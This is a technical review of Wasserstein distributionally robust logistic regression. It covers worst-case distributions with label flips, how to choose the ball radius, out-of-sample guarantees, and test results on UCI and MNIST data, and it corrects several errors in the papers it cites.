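|---|---|---|---|---|---|
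| A | 0.5 | +1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | +1 | 4 | 0.018 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.127 | 1 |
| D | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.25, on the wrong side |

The average log-loss is 0.358. When κ is infinite, the adversary can only move features, which adds 2 to the loss per unit of transport budget, so the worst-case loss is 0.358 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.558.

Now let κ = 1. At λ = 2, the lowest value allowed, the formula adds 0.2 for the budget and (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 for sample B, for a total of 0.7. At λ = 4, it adds 0.4 for the budget and nothing for B. The total falls until λ = 4 and rises after that, so the minimum is at λ = 4 and the worst-case loss is 0.758.

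Flipping the label on 0.1 of B's mass of 0.25 uses the whole budget of 0.1 and raises the expected loss by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Sample C lies exactly κ from the boundary, so flipping its label would raise the expected loss by 2 per unit of budget, the same as moving features.

The label-uncertainty term is zero at this optimum, even though the adversary only flips labels. The flips affect the worst-case loss entirely through the higher λ. The size of the term is therefore a poor measure of how much label errors matter. A better measure is the difference between the worst-case losses with finite and infinite κ, which is 0.2 here.

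A smaller κ widens this difference. At κ = 0.5 the worst-case loss is 1.158, while at any κ of 2 or more it is 0.558 again, because no sample lies farther than 2 from the boundary. With κ fixed at 1, the worst-case loss rises by 4 per unit of radius until ε = 0.25, when the adversary has flipped all of B, and by 2 per unit after that.

### Worst cases that no distribution attains

Theorem 3.17 of the 2019 paper describes the distributions themselves. Let α_i be the share of sample i that changes label and θ the part of the budget that goes to moving features. For the log-loss with unrestricted features, the adversary's problem is the linear program

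maximise average log-loss + (1/N) Σ α_i m_i + θ‖β‖*

subject to θ + (κ/N) Σ α_i = ε, 0 ≤ α_i ≤ 1 and θ ≥ 0.

Its solution gives how much of each label to flip. To use up θ, the construction takes a share η of a single sample, a mass of η/N, and moves it a distance of θN/η. The mass times the distance is θ however small η is, and the expected loss approaches the supremum as η shrinks to zero.

The printed theorem has a sign error. It moves the chosen sample in the direction that increases β·x, which raises the log-loss only if the sample's label is −1, and a sample labeled +1 has to move in the opposite direction.

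In the four-sample example with κ infinite, the adversary can spend its budget of 0.1 on sample A in many ways:

| Mass moved | Distance | New feature value | Gain in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.071 |
| 0.025 | 4 | −3.5 | 0.167 |
| 0.0025 | 40 | −39.5 | 0.197 |
| 0.00025 | 400 | −399.5 | 0.1997 |

The gain approaches 0.2 but never reaches it. The slope of the log-loss is always below its Lipschitz constant of 1, so moving mass raises the expected loss by strictly less than ‖β‖* per unit of Wasserstein distance. The limiting distribution does not attain the gain either. As the moved mass vanishes, the distributions converge to the empirical one, whose expected loss is only 0.358. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn gave an early example of the same behaviour, in which a sequence of two-point distributions approaches a worst-case value that no distribution attains.

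The choice of which sample to move affects the gain until the limit is reached. For example, moving 0.0025 of the misclassified sample D by 40 gains 0.199, slightly more than the same move gains with A.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* links the existence of a worst-case distribution to how much the loss grows per unit of distance far from the data. For the log-loss, this rate is ‖β‖*. A worst-case distribution exists if the optimal λ exceeds this rate. In the example with κ = 1, λ is 4 and ‖β‖* is 2, and flipping 0.1 of B attains the worst-case loss of 0.758.

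If a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most N + 1 points. For flipped labels, this is because the adversary flips whole samples until the remaining budget can't cover another, so it splits at most one. Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020), in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*, later gave shorter proofs of existence and sparsity results of this kind, with necessary and sufficient conditions that are easy to check.

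Logistic regression with bounded weights may have no worst-case distribution when some features are numerical and unbounded. In the example at κ = 3, flipping B's label gives only 4/3, so moving features is the best option, and no distribution attains the supremum. Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022) therefore claim too much in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features* when they state that a worst-case distribution on at most N + 1 points always exists. If all features are categorical, the data can take only finitely many values, so some distribution does attain the supremum.

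The adversary can also raise the worst-case loss by splitting samples. In the robust classifiers of Xu and colleagues, the adversary can move only whole samples, which makes no difference for the hinge loss on non-separable data. For the log-loss, this restriction lowers the worst-case loss because the slope is steepest only at infinity, as the 2019 paper notes. In the example, the best whole-sample move shifts D by 0.4 and gives a loss of 0.500, compared with 0.558 when the adversary may split samples. For a fixed β and radius, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, because each sample carries less of the mass as N grows and can therefore move farther.

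Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues write that no efficient method is known for computing the whole-sample worst case when the equality fails. This looks too pessimistic for the log-loss with unrestricted features. The total loss is a convex function of the moves, so it is largest when one sample receives the entire budget, and the worst case can be found by comparing N candidates, one per sample.

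### The objection that the worst cases are implausible

A feature value of −399.5 is implausible in data that range from −1 to 2. In *Decomposition Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Optimization using Wasserstein Metric*, Luo and Mehrotra (2017) object that unbounded features are "not practical" in healthcare, where quantities such as heart rate and blood pressure have natural limits. Selvi and colleagues call such worst cases "nonsensical" and give an example in which a feature that can only be −1 or +1 takes the value 15,312. They argue that guarding against these cases makes the model too conservative.

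If the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss, even if the ball also contains many unrealistic distributions. Including them may make the bound higher than necessary.

In the four-sample example, limiting the feature's range lowers the worst-case loss only slightly. If κ is infinite and the feature must stay between −2 and 2, the adversary's best move is to shift 0.057 of D's mass from 0.25 to 2, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.532 instead of 0.558. Most of the increase over the average log-loss of 0.358 therefore comes from a believable scenario in which a few more negative samples have a feature value that already occurs in the data.

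The objection is stronger when the data lie at the ends of their range. An example is the earlier pair of samples, (1, +1) and (−1, −1), with ε = 0.1 and the feature now restricted to the interval from −1 to 1. Moving a unit of mass from one end to the other adds 2 to the Wasserstein distance and raises the expected loss by β, so the adversary gains β/2 per unit of distance, half of what it gained without the restriction. Training now gives β = log 19 ≈ 2.9 instead of log 9 ≈ 2.2, and the predicted probability at x = 1 rises from 0.9 to 0.95. If the modeller knows the feature's range, leaving the feature unrestricted makes the model noticeably more cautious than it needs to be.

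But in this case doubling the radius to 0.2 gives exactly log 9 again. A user who tunes ε on held-out data might therefore get the same classifier under either model. Selvi and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may reduce the harm, but do not accept it as a reason to treat categorical features as continuous.

The more direct reply is to exclude impossible data points from the start. The 2019 paper allows the modeller to restrict the support, the set of values that the data can take. A cholesterol concentration, for instance, cannot be negative. If there are no hard limits, the modeller can use a region, such as an ellipsoid, that contains the data with a prescribed probability. (Another option is to cap the distance that any point may move, an approach that matters for neural networks.)

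Luo and Mehrotra tried a restricted support on 11 public data sets, with 50 to 150 training samples and trusted labels. For each class, they confined every feature to within one standard deviation of its mean. That seems much too tight, because their formulation assumes that the support contains the training samples. About a third of normally distributed values lie outside that range, and with ten independent normal features only about 2% of samples would fall inside the box. A wider box would have avoided this problem and still ruled out absurd values.

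### Why limits on the features complicate the log-loss

The program for unrestricted features is simple because the adversary's best choice for each sample is either to leave it in place or to move it without limit, and the constraint λ ≥ ‖β‖* rules out unlimited moves.

This all-or-nothing property no longer holds when the support is bounded. A multiplier λ below ‖β‖* no longer makes the maximum of the loss minus λ times the distance moved infinite, so the best move can be finite, perhaps to a corner of the box. Finding it requires maximising a difference of two convex functions, which can have several local maxima.

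Losses made of finitely many straight pieces avoid the difficulty. The loss is linear in x on each piece, and a linear function minus a norm is concave, so its maximum over a convex support is easy to characterise by duality. The hinge loss has two pieces, zero and 1 − margin, and the 2019 paper gives a finite convex program for it with support constraints. The log-loss is the upper envelope of infinitely many lines, and the same derivation would need a separate constraint for each line. Selvi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no tractable reformulation of the log-loss with support constraints appeared to be known.

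The log-loss can still be approximated by the highest of eleven lines with slopes 0, −0.1, −0.2 and so on down to −1, each touching or approaching it from below. The highest line is within 0.04 of the log-loss at every margin, so replacing the log-loss with it lowers the worst-case loss by at most 0.04 and gives a finite convex program again. This program is much larger than the original because it has a vector of n auxiliary variables for every sample, line and label. For 1,000 samples and 10 features, that comes to 220,000 variables, compared with 1,011 in the original program.

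Luo and Mehrotra keep the log-loss and search for the worst-case points during training. Their algorithm first trains against a finite list of scenarios, then looks for a feature vector for each sample that violates the constraints. It adds any it finds to the list and trains again. The search uses branch and bound, which divides the range of possible scores into smaller intervals and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. They report that their method takes up to roughly 100 times as long as plain logistic regression, but in their detailed results the ratio ranges from 19 to 292. The highest ratio was on a radar data set with 34 features, where training on 100 samples took 442 seconds instead of 1.5.

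### Worst-case images of handwritten digits

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues computed worst-case distributions for images of handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. They used the hinge loss, which let them restrict every pixel to intensities between 0 and 1 and find a distribution that attains the worst case. They fixed the classifier in advance at weights that minimise the ordinary hinge loss. For illustration, they took only the first ten images as training samples and varied the radius from 0 to 1.

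Every training image had exactly one counterpart in the worst-case distribution, carrying the image's full mass of 1/10, although the adversary could have split each image into four versions, one for each combination of label and piece of the hinge loss. Each solution therefore amounts to an altered training set of ten images. The distortions became more severe as the radius grew. All the labels stayed the same when κ was infinite, but when κ was 0 the adversary could also flip them without adding to the transport distance.

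One suggested use of such distributions is to stress-test a trained classifier, and the pictures let a person judge whether a given radius allows believable changes. They are of little help for the log-loss without pixel limits, where the picture would show an image with intensities far outside the possible range, carrying a minute fraction of one sample's probability. The setting κ = 0 is also useful only for a classifier that is already trained. If flipping a label adds nothing to the Wasserstein distance, the adversary can give every sample whichever label has the higher loss, and training would return β = 0.

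## How large the ball must be, and what it then guarantees

When labels are trusted, the radius ε is also the penalty coefficient, so choosing the size of the ball also sets the amount of regularisation. The obvious rule is to make the ball large enough to contain the distribution that produced the data. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the expected log-loss under that distribution.

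### The 2015 guarantee

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved an out-of-sample guarantee alongside their convex reformulation. It assumes that the training samples are independent draws and that the features are light-tailed, meaning that the expected value of exp(‖2x‖^a) is finite for some a > 1. For any failure probability η, there is a radius ε_N(η) at which the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training set. When it does, the true expected log-loss of every weight vector β is at most its worst-case expected log-loss over the ball. This bound therefore holds even for the β trained on the same samples, for which it equals the optimal value of the training problem and can be computed without test data.

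Bounded features are light-tailed, and Gaussian features are too for any a below 2. The 2015 and 2019 papers also mistakenly list the exponential distribution. When a > 1, exp(‖2x‖^a) grows faster than an exponential density decays, so the expectation is infinite.

The proof uses a theorem of Fournier and Guillin on how quickly an empirical distribution approaches the true one in Wasserstein distance. In the form that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues gave in 2019, for two or more features and large N, the radius is

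ε_N(η) = (log(c₁/η) / (c₂N))^(1/(n+1)).

For small N, where the formula would give a radius above 1, the exponent is 1/a instead. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the ground metric, the number of features and how light the tails of the true distribution are. Since that distribution is unknown, the formula gives the rate at which the radius can shrink as N grows, but can't be used to calculate the radius itself. The constants get worse as κ grows. At infinite κ the theorem doesn't apply, because the true distribution is then almost always infinitely far from the empirical one.

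The radius does tend to zero, so with enough data the trained weights approach the best ones. But it does so very slowly. Halving ε takes 2^(n+1) times as many samples, which is 2,048 times as many for 10 features and about 2.1 million times as many for 20. (The 2019 paper puts the factor at 2^n, which fits the exponent 1/n printed in 2015 but not its own formula.)

### Why containing the true distribution costs so much

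The rate is slow because the true distribution may spread over the whole feature space, while the empirical distribution puts all its mass on N points. Each bit of mass therefore has to move at least as far as the nearest sample.

The main simulation in the 2015 paper shows how far that is. It has 10 independent standard normal features, the ℓ∞ norm measures feature distances, and κ = 1. The points within r of a sample form a cube of volume (2r)^10, and the density is nowhere above (2π)^(−5). At most a share N(2r)^10 (2π)^(−5) of the true distribution therefore lies within r of any sample. Integrating the remaining share over r gives a lower bound on the average distance:

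Wasserstein distance ≥ (10/11) √(π/2) N^(−1/10).

This is 0.90 for N = 10, 0.72 for N = 100 and 0.57 for N = 1,000, whatever samples one happens to draw.

Those radii are too large to be useful. The true weights in the simulation are (10, 0, …, 0), so the sign of the first feature nearly determines the label. Yet training returns β = 0 once ε reaches the norm of (1/2N) Σ y_i x_i, which is about 0.39 here. With 1,000 samples, any ball that contains the true distribution gives zero weights and guarantees only the trivial bound that the true log-loss is at most log 2. It would take more than 40,000 samples for a ball to contain the true distribution and still give a nonzero weight.

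### What the bound needs instead

The ball can miss the true distribution and still give a valid bound. With infinite κ, the bound for a given β is

true log-loss ≤ average log-loss + ε‖β‖*,

which holds whenever

ε ≥ (true log-loss − average log-loss) / ‖β‖*.

The numerator is the error of an average of N independent numbers. By the central limit theorem, it is of order 1/√N for a fixed β, however many features there are.

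In the simulation, the log-loss at the true weights has a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. With 1,000 samples, the average falls short of the mean by more than 1.645 × 0.41/√1,000 ≈ 0.021 in only 5% of training sets. The dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, which is 10 for these weights, so a radius of 0.0021 is enough. Containing the true distribution takes a radius at least 270 times larger. (A finite κ only helps the bound, since it adds distributions to the ball.)

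The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem explains the difference. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference in expected value over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. If the ball contains the true distribution, its radius therefore bounds the difference between the sample average and the true expected value for all of these functions, including very irregular ones that track the gaps between samples. Logistic regression needs this bound only for log-losses, a family with n parameters, which is why Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues called the containment result "too powerful for our purposes".

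Since training chooses β after seeing the data, the inequality has to hold for all candidate weights together. Their 2019 theorem achieves this for any Lipschitz loss, including the log-loss, with light-tailed features and two limits on the weights: ‖β‖* must be at least some b > 0, and no single weight may vary by more than B across the candidates. The required radius is

ε ≥ (2B / (b√N)) · [M n A + √((n log √N + log(c₃/η)) / c₄)],

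where A bounds the light-tail expectation and M is the largest dual norm of a unit coordinate vector, which is 1 for the usual norms. Four times the data now roughly halves the radius, whatever the number of features.

The dimension n no longer appears in the exponent, but the first term in the brackets is proportional to it, and the theorem also requires N ≥ (16n/c₄)². Even 20 features would require more than 100,000 samples if the unknown constant c₄ were 1.

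The lower limit b is awkward too, as the paper concedes for classification. It rules out β = 0, and the radius blows up as b approaches zero. For the log-loss this limit looks unnecessary. Near β = 0 the log-loss is approximately log 2 − y β·x/2, so the gap between true and average loss is at most about

½ ‖(1/N) Σ y_i x_i − E[yx]‖ · ‖β‖*.

Dividing by ‖β‖* leaves a quantity of order 1/√N, and small weights need no special treatment.

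### A rule that computes the radius from data

None of these formulas gives a value of ε that a user can enter. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, get one by requiring only that the ball contain some distribution for which the true weights are optimal, even if it does not contain the true distribution.

Let R(β) be the Wasserstein distance from the empirical distribution to the nearest distribution under which the weights β minimise the expected log-loss, and let β₀ be the true weights. The rule sets ε to the smallest value that is at least R(β₀) with a chosen probability, say 95%.

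Estimating a mean is the simplest example. The data must be moved until their mean equals the true mean, and the least transport that does this equals the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. R is therefore the error of the sample mean, and the 95% radius is about 1.96σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the data. Matching the true mean takes far less transport than matching the whole true distribution. In logistic regression, the data must instead be moved until the gradient of the expected loss, which has n entries, is zero at β₀.

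For the log-loss with infinite κ, Blanchet and colleagues show that √N R(β₀) has a limiting distribution whose quantiles are no higher than those of ‖Z‖. Here Z is a normal vector with mean zero and covariance E[xxᵀ], and the norm is the ground norm on the features. To choose the radius, one can therefore estimate E[xxᵀ] from the training data, simulate Z many times, take the 95th percentile of ‖Z‖ and divide it by √N. This requires neither the labels nor the true weights.

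For 10 independent features of variance 1, the recipe gives a radius of 2.80/√N with the ℓ∞ ground norm, which leads to an ℓ1 penalty, and 4.3/√N with the Euclidean norm, which leads to an ℓ2 penalty. For 1,000 such features, the radii are 4.05/√N and 33/√N. The ℓ1 penalty's coefficient therefore grows only slightly as irrelevant features are added, while the ℓ2 penalty's coefficient grows like √n, where n is the number of features. The theorem keeps n fixed while N tends to infinity, so it supports the figures for 1,000 features only when N is much larger than 1,000.

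It also assumes that the logistic model is correct, that the features have a density (which excludes categorical features) and that labels cannot change. It covers the log-loss only in the form of regularised logistic regression.

The resulting guarantee is that, in large samples, with probability at least 1 − 2α for a chosen α, the optimal worst-case loss lies within C/√N of the lowest true loss that any weights achieve. Unlike the 2015 guarantee, it doesn't certify that the true loss of the trained weights is below the reported value.

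The numerical tests of the rule all use square-root Lasso, a linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty. With 300 features and 350 samples, the rule gave a mean squared test error of 122.6, compared with 117.3 for cross-validation and 702.7 for ordinary least squares. On a diabetes data set the errors were 0.60, 0.57 and 1.38, in the same order. The rule came close to cross-validation with a single training run, which saves computation on large problems. For square-root Lasso, Blanchet and colleagues also prove a version that allows more features than samples, with a penalty coefficient of order √(log n / N). They give no such result for logistic regression, where it would be especially useful because data with more features than samples are usually separable.

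### Exact bounds beyond linear models

The 2019 argument depends on the fact that the worst-case loss of a linear model equals an average loss plus a penalty. Other models have no such formula, and bounds for them took longer to prove.

In 2022 Rui Gao derived finite-sample bounds that avoid the dimension problem for a broad class of losses. According to Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, these bounds carry extra error terms that vanish only as the radius goes to zero. The bounds therefore guarantee that the true loss is at most the worst-case loss plus a remainder, so the worst-case loss computed in training is no longer an upper bound by itself. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, credit Gao with exact results for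 linear regression, which do not cover the log-loss.

Azizian and colleagues removed the remainder. They assume a type-2 Wasserstein ball, data in a bounded convex set, and losses with smooth derivatives. Their bound holds for radii between a lower limit of order 1/√N and an upper limit that hardly depends on N. The upper limit comes from a critical radius, at which the adversary can move all the mass to points of maximum loss for at least one candidate model. Beyond that radius, the model's worst-case loss no longer depends on the data. Because the radius need not shrink as N grows, the bound can also cover test data whose distribution differs somewhat from the training data's.

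Their first worked example is logistic regression, with weights that are bounded and kept away from zero. The example merges features and label into the single vector −yx. Flipping the label then moves this vector to its negative, a distance of 2‖x‖, so κ is no longer a separate choice as it was in the 2015 model. The theorem covers the log-loss, but not exactly that model.

Le and Malick do cover that model. They allow almost any transport cost, including a feature distance plus κ for a flip, and any continuous loss, provided the data and the weights stay in bounded sets. They again list logistic regression as an example. Weights of exactly zero must still be excluded, because the loss is then constant, so every point is a maximum and the critical radius is zero. This exclusion makes no practical difference, since the bound holds trivially for β = 0.

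Their constants are a much bigger obstacle. The radius ε must exceed α/√N, where α depends on the largest possible loss, the complexity of the model class and a lower bound on the dual variable λ. Suppose the loss never exceeds 1, the lower bound on λ is 1, and the complexity term is zero, which makes α smaller than it would be in practice. At 95% confidence, α is still 197, so the radius would have to exceed 6.2 with 1,000 samples and 0.2 with a million. The theorem establishes the 1/√N rate, but its constants are too large to help in choosing ε.

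The most recent of these results comes from Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*. They distinguish radii that shrink with N, which suit protection against overfitting, from a fixed radius, which suits protection against deliberate manipulation of inputs. They study the fixed case, assuming that the loss is bounded and Lipschitz in the features and that labels cannot change. The log-loss qualifies if features and weights are bounded.

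Their bound compares the optimal worst-case loss over a ball around the training data with the optimal worst-case loss over a ball around the true distribution. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 1,000 samples, the probability that the first exceeds the second by more than 0.039 plus a complexity term is at most 5%. The same limit applies to the probability that the second exceeds the first by that much. The result bounds the effect of sampling error on the robust problem, but it does not show how large to make the ball.

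### Coverage in simulations

In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used a simulation to measure directly how large the ball must be for the inequality to hold. They drew 100 training sets of each size, trained on each at a range of radii, and estimated the true log-loss on 10,000 test samples. They counted the runs in which this estimate was at or below the optimal worst-case loss. The third column below gives the radius at which this held in 95% of runs. The other two columns give the values from the geometric lower bound and the profile recipe for the same features and norm.

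| N | Least radius that can contain the true distribution | Radius with 95% coverage in the simulation | Radius from the profile recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.089 |

In the simulation, the bound holds in 95% of runs even though the ball is far too small to contain the true distribution. The paper describes this share of successful runs as the probability that the ball contains the true distribution, which can't be right, because at these radii the ball never does.

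The profile recipe is also very cautious here, by a factor of about 30 at N = 1,000, partly because it replaces the exact limit with a simpler upper bound. In the exact limit, each sample is weighted in proportion to the squared probability that the true model gives to the wrong label. For nine of the ten features in this simulation, this weighting lowers the standard deviation of the corresponding entry of Z from 1 to 0.2.

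The radii in the third column fall roughly as 1/N, faster than any of the theorems predict. The 2015 paper says this agrees with its small-sample formula, whose exponent 1/a is close to 1, but the 2019 version restricts that formula to radii above 1. For radii below 1, ten times the data should shrink the radius by a factor of only 10^(1/11) ≈ 1.23.

A likelier explanation is overfitting. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood, the test loss exceeds the training loss by about n/N on average. In small samples this gap is larger than the sampling error, but the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N and eventually exceeds it. At N = 1,000 the two are already similar, with the gap at about 0.010 and the sampling error at about 0.013. If this explanation is correct, the radius should fall more slowly from there on, and in the last step of the table it falls by a factor of about 7 instead of 10.

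The 2019 experiment is consistent with this. It used the synthetic threenorm problem, with 20 features, between 10 and 1,000 training samples, and 1,000 trials. The loss was the hinge loss with κ infinite, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about logistic regression. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared the radius chosen by cross-validation, the radius with the lowest test error, and the smallest radius at which the bound held in 95% of trials. All three fell approximately as 1/√N, even though the experiment placed no limits on the weights. The researchers take this as a sign that their theorem may hold under weaker conditions.

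### Bounds on the misclassification probability

Users of a classifier often care less about the log-loss than about how often it is wrong. For fixed weights β, the 2015 paper computes the highest and lowest misclassification probability over the ball, each with a linear program. With m_i for the margin of sample i, the program for the highest is

minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i over nonnegative λ, s_i, r_i and t_i

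subject to, for every sample i,

1 − r_i m_i ≤ s_i,

1 + t_i m_i − λκ ≤ s_i,

r_i‖β‖* ≤ λ and t_i‖β‖* ≤ λ.

It is linear because β is no longer a variable. The auxiliary variables r_i and t_i are easy to eliminate. A misclassified sample has s_i = 1. A correctly classified sample at distance d_i = m_i/‖β‖* from the boundary has

s_i = max(0, 1 − λ min(d_i, κ)).

The adversary can make a correctly classified sample wrong by moving it to the boundary, which uses d_i of the budget ε per unit of mass, or by flipping its label, which uses κ per unit. It starts with the samples that need the least budget per unit of mass and continues until the budget runs out, so sorting the samples by this amount solves the program. The same method gives the lowest misclassification probability, except that the budget is used to correct misclassified samples.

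The four-sample example from the previous section (β = 2, ε = 0.1, κ = 1) shows how wide the interval can get. One sample in four is misclassified, at a distance of 0.25 from the boundary. Correcting it uses 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 of the transport budget of 0.1, so the lower bound is 0. The nearest correctly classified sample is 0.5 from the boundary, so the budget can move 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of the mass across, and the upper bound is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. This worst case moves the correctly classified sample nearest the boundary, whereas the worst case for the log-loss, at the same κ, moved the sample farthest from it.

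If the ball contains the true distribution, both bounds hold, so the interval has confidence 1 − η. The 2015 paper states 1 − 2η because it adds the failure probabilities of the two bounds, but both failures come from the same event, the ball missing the true distribution.

On the Ionosphere data, radar measurements with 34 features, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtained an interval of [0, 0.19] at a radius of about 0.05, and it contained the error rate on test data in 95% of trials. Robust logistic regression misclassified about 13% of the test samples in the same paper, so the upper bound is reasonably informative, but the lower bound of 0 is uninformative. For comparison, a held-out set of 100 samples with 13 errors would give a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 21%. The robust interval would have the advantage of not requiring held-out data, but they needed test data to find the radius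 that gives 95% coverage.

On threenorm, with 100 training samples, the 2019 paper reports the interval [0.008, 0.162] at a radius of about 0.009, again with 95% coverage. This is hard to reconcile with the problem as the paper describes it. The negative class is an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at opposite points, so any hyperplane through the origin misclassifies exactly half of it. With equally frequent classes, no classifier of the form β·x can have an error rate below 25%. An intercept lowers the minimum to 15.9%, just inside the interval, but weights fitted to 100 samples with 20 features would rarely come that close to the minimum. The experiment may have differed from its description, but either way the interval is poor evidence that the method works.

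The theory behind these intervals is also weaker than for the log-loss. The error-counting loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it is not Lipschitz, and the 2019 theorem with radii of order 1/√N doesn't apply. The remaining guarantee holds only when the ball contains the true distribution. In the simulation with 10 features and 1,000 samples, a ball of radius 0.57 includes a distribution under which about 94% of the mass is misclassified, even when β equals the true weights.

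### What remains after cross-validation

In practice, users tune ε. In fivefold cross-validation, they split the training data into five parts, train on four and measure the error on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been held out once, and keep the ε with the lowest average error. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues chose both ε and κ this way in most of their 2019 comparisons, and they call it the typical approach.

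The bound can still hold when ε is chosen from the data. If the true loss is at most the worst-case loss for every candidate β at some radius, the same is true at every larger radius, because enlarging the ball cannot lower the worst-case loss. Any procedure that selects a radius at least that large therefore keeps the guarantee, however it uses the data. But computing that radius requires knowing the true distribution. Cross-validation instead selects a radius that gives low error on held-out samples, and the bound may well fail at that radius for many training sets.

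In the 2015 simulation, the two goals were met at similar radii. Average accuracy rose with ε while the bound still failed in some runs, and fell once the bound held in nearly all of them. However, this was one synthetic problem with a correct model, and it does not justify treating the worst-case loss at a tuned radius as a 95% bound. A user who needs such a bound would do better to evaluate the final classifier on samples not used for training or tuning.

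The theory can still help adjust a tuned radius when more data arrive. At the 1/√N rate, a radius of 0.02 tuned on 1,000 samples becomes 0.01 with 4,000, which is a sensible place to start the next search.

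## Test results of the linear models

With infinite κ, the robust model is ordinary regularised logistic regression, which was widely used long before 2015. The practical case for the new model therefore depends on whether a finite κ gives better predictions on new data.

### The 2015 comparison

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared plain logistic regression, regularised logistic regression (infinite κ) and the robust model with κ = 1 on six tasks. Three came from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small data sets: Ionosphere, which contains radar data; Breast Cancer; and Thoracic Surgery, which involves predicting whether a lung cancer patient dies within a year of an operation. The other three tasks each involved distinguishing between two similar MNIST digits.

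In each of 100 trials, the models were trained on a random 60% of a UCI data set and tested on the rest. For MNIST, they were trained on 1,000 random images and tested on the complete test set. The table gives the average accuracy and the average tail loss, which is the mean of the largest log-losses on the test data (known in finance as the conditional value-at-risk).

| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, regularised | Accuracy, robust | Tail loss, plain | Tail loss, regularised | Tail loss, robust |
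|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 84.8% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 10.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Thoracic Surgery | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.8% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Breast Cancer | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.8% | 20.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 3.9 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| MNIST 4 vs 9 | 93.7% | 94.6% | 95.1% | 8.7 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| MNIST 5 vs 6 | 94.9% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 14.1 | 1.35 | 0.84 |

The robust model has the highest accuracy and the lowest tail loss in every row. Its accuracy is 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points higher than regularised logistic regression's, and its tail loss is 4% to 43% lower. Selvi and colleagues later called this performance "promising".

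On the UCI data, the accuracy gains are small compared with the spread over trials. On Ionosphere, the robust model gains 0.9 points, which is little more than one extra correct prediction per test set of 140. The standard deviation is 3.1 points for the regularised model and 2.6 for the robust one. If the 100 trials were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.4 points. But all the trials re-split the same 351 samples, so the averages mostly show how the models perform on this particular data set.

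The Thoracic Surgery results are also weak evidence, because always predicting survival is more accurate than all three models. Of the 470 patients, 400 survived the first year, so that prediction is right 85.1% of the time. The 2015 model has no intercept, so it cannot easily learn that one label is much more common.

The MNIST gains are more reliable. They range from 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points, with standard deviations of at most 0.5. On 5 vs 6, the gain is about 18 more correctly classified images out of 1,850.

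On MNIST, the meaningful comparison is with regularised logistic regression, because plain logistic regression is a weak baseline. An image has 784 pixels, so 1,000 training images are almost certainly linearly separable, and the plain model's results depend on where the solver stopped.

### Tail losses

A log-loss of 4.2 means the model gave the true label a probability of 1.5%, and a log-loss of 3.5 means 3%. On Ionosphere, the regularised and robust models are both still badly overconfident on their worst samples, though the robust one is somewhat less so. Most of the improvement over plain logistic regression comes from adding the ordinary penalty. On Breast Cancer, that penalty cuts the tail loss by 19.0, and the finite κ cuts it by another 0.4.

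Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues do not state what share of the test samples the tail covers in these tests. On MNIST 1 vs 7 it must be at least 2.5%, because the robust model misclassifies 1.4% of the images, each with a log-loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the tail average is 0.38.

There is a simple reason why a finite κ should help more with tail losses than with accuracy. Suppose that ε/κ is below 1/N, so that the adversary cannot flip even one whole label. The worst-case loss of β is then

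average log-loss + ε max(‖β‖*, M/κ),

where M is the largest margin in the training set. This follows from the earlier formula for the worst-case loss, because the best λ is then the smallest one for which no margin exceeds λκ. If M/κ is the larger of the two terms, training penalises the model's most confident correct prediction. A smaller M limits the log-loss on a test sample that has similar features but the opposite label.

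The only radius the paper gives for a classifier trained on real data, ε = 0.003 on Ionosphere, falls in this range. With κ = 1 and about 211 training samples, the adversary can flip less than two thirds of one label. The features lie between −1 and 1. Distances are measured in the ℓ1 norm, so ‖β‖* is the largest absolute weight. The margin sums contributions from 34 features and will usually be much larger than any single weight.

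In the same paper, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues simulated how the radius ε affects the largest test losses. They drew a random true weight vector of Euclidean length 1 and 100 training samples with 10 standard normal features each. They trained with κ = 1 at radii from 0 to 0.5 and averaged the results over 100 runs. As ε grew, the mean of the worst few percent of test losses fell, until at ε = 0.1 the weights were nearly zero and every log-loss was close to log 2.

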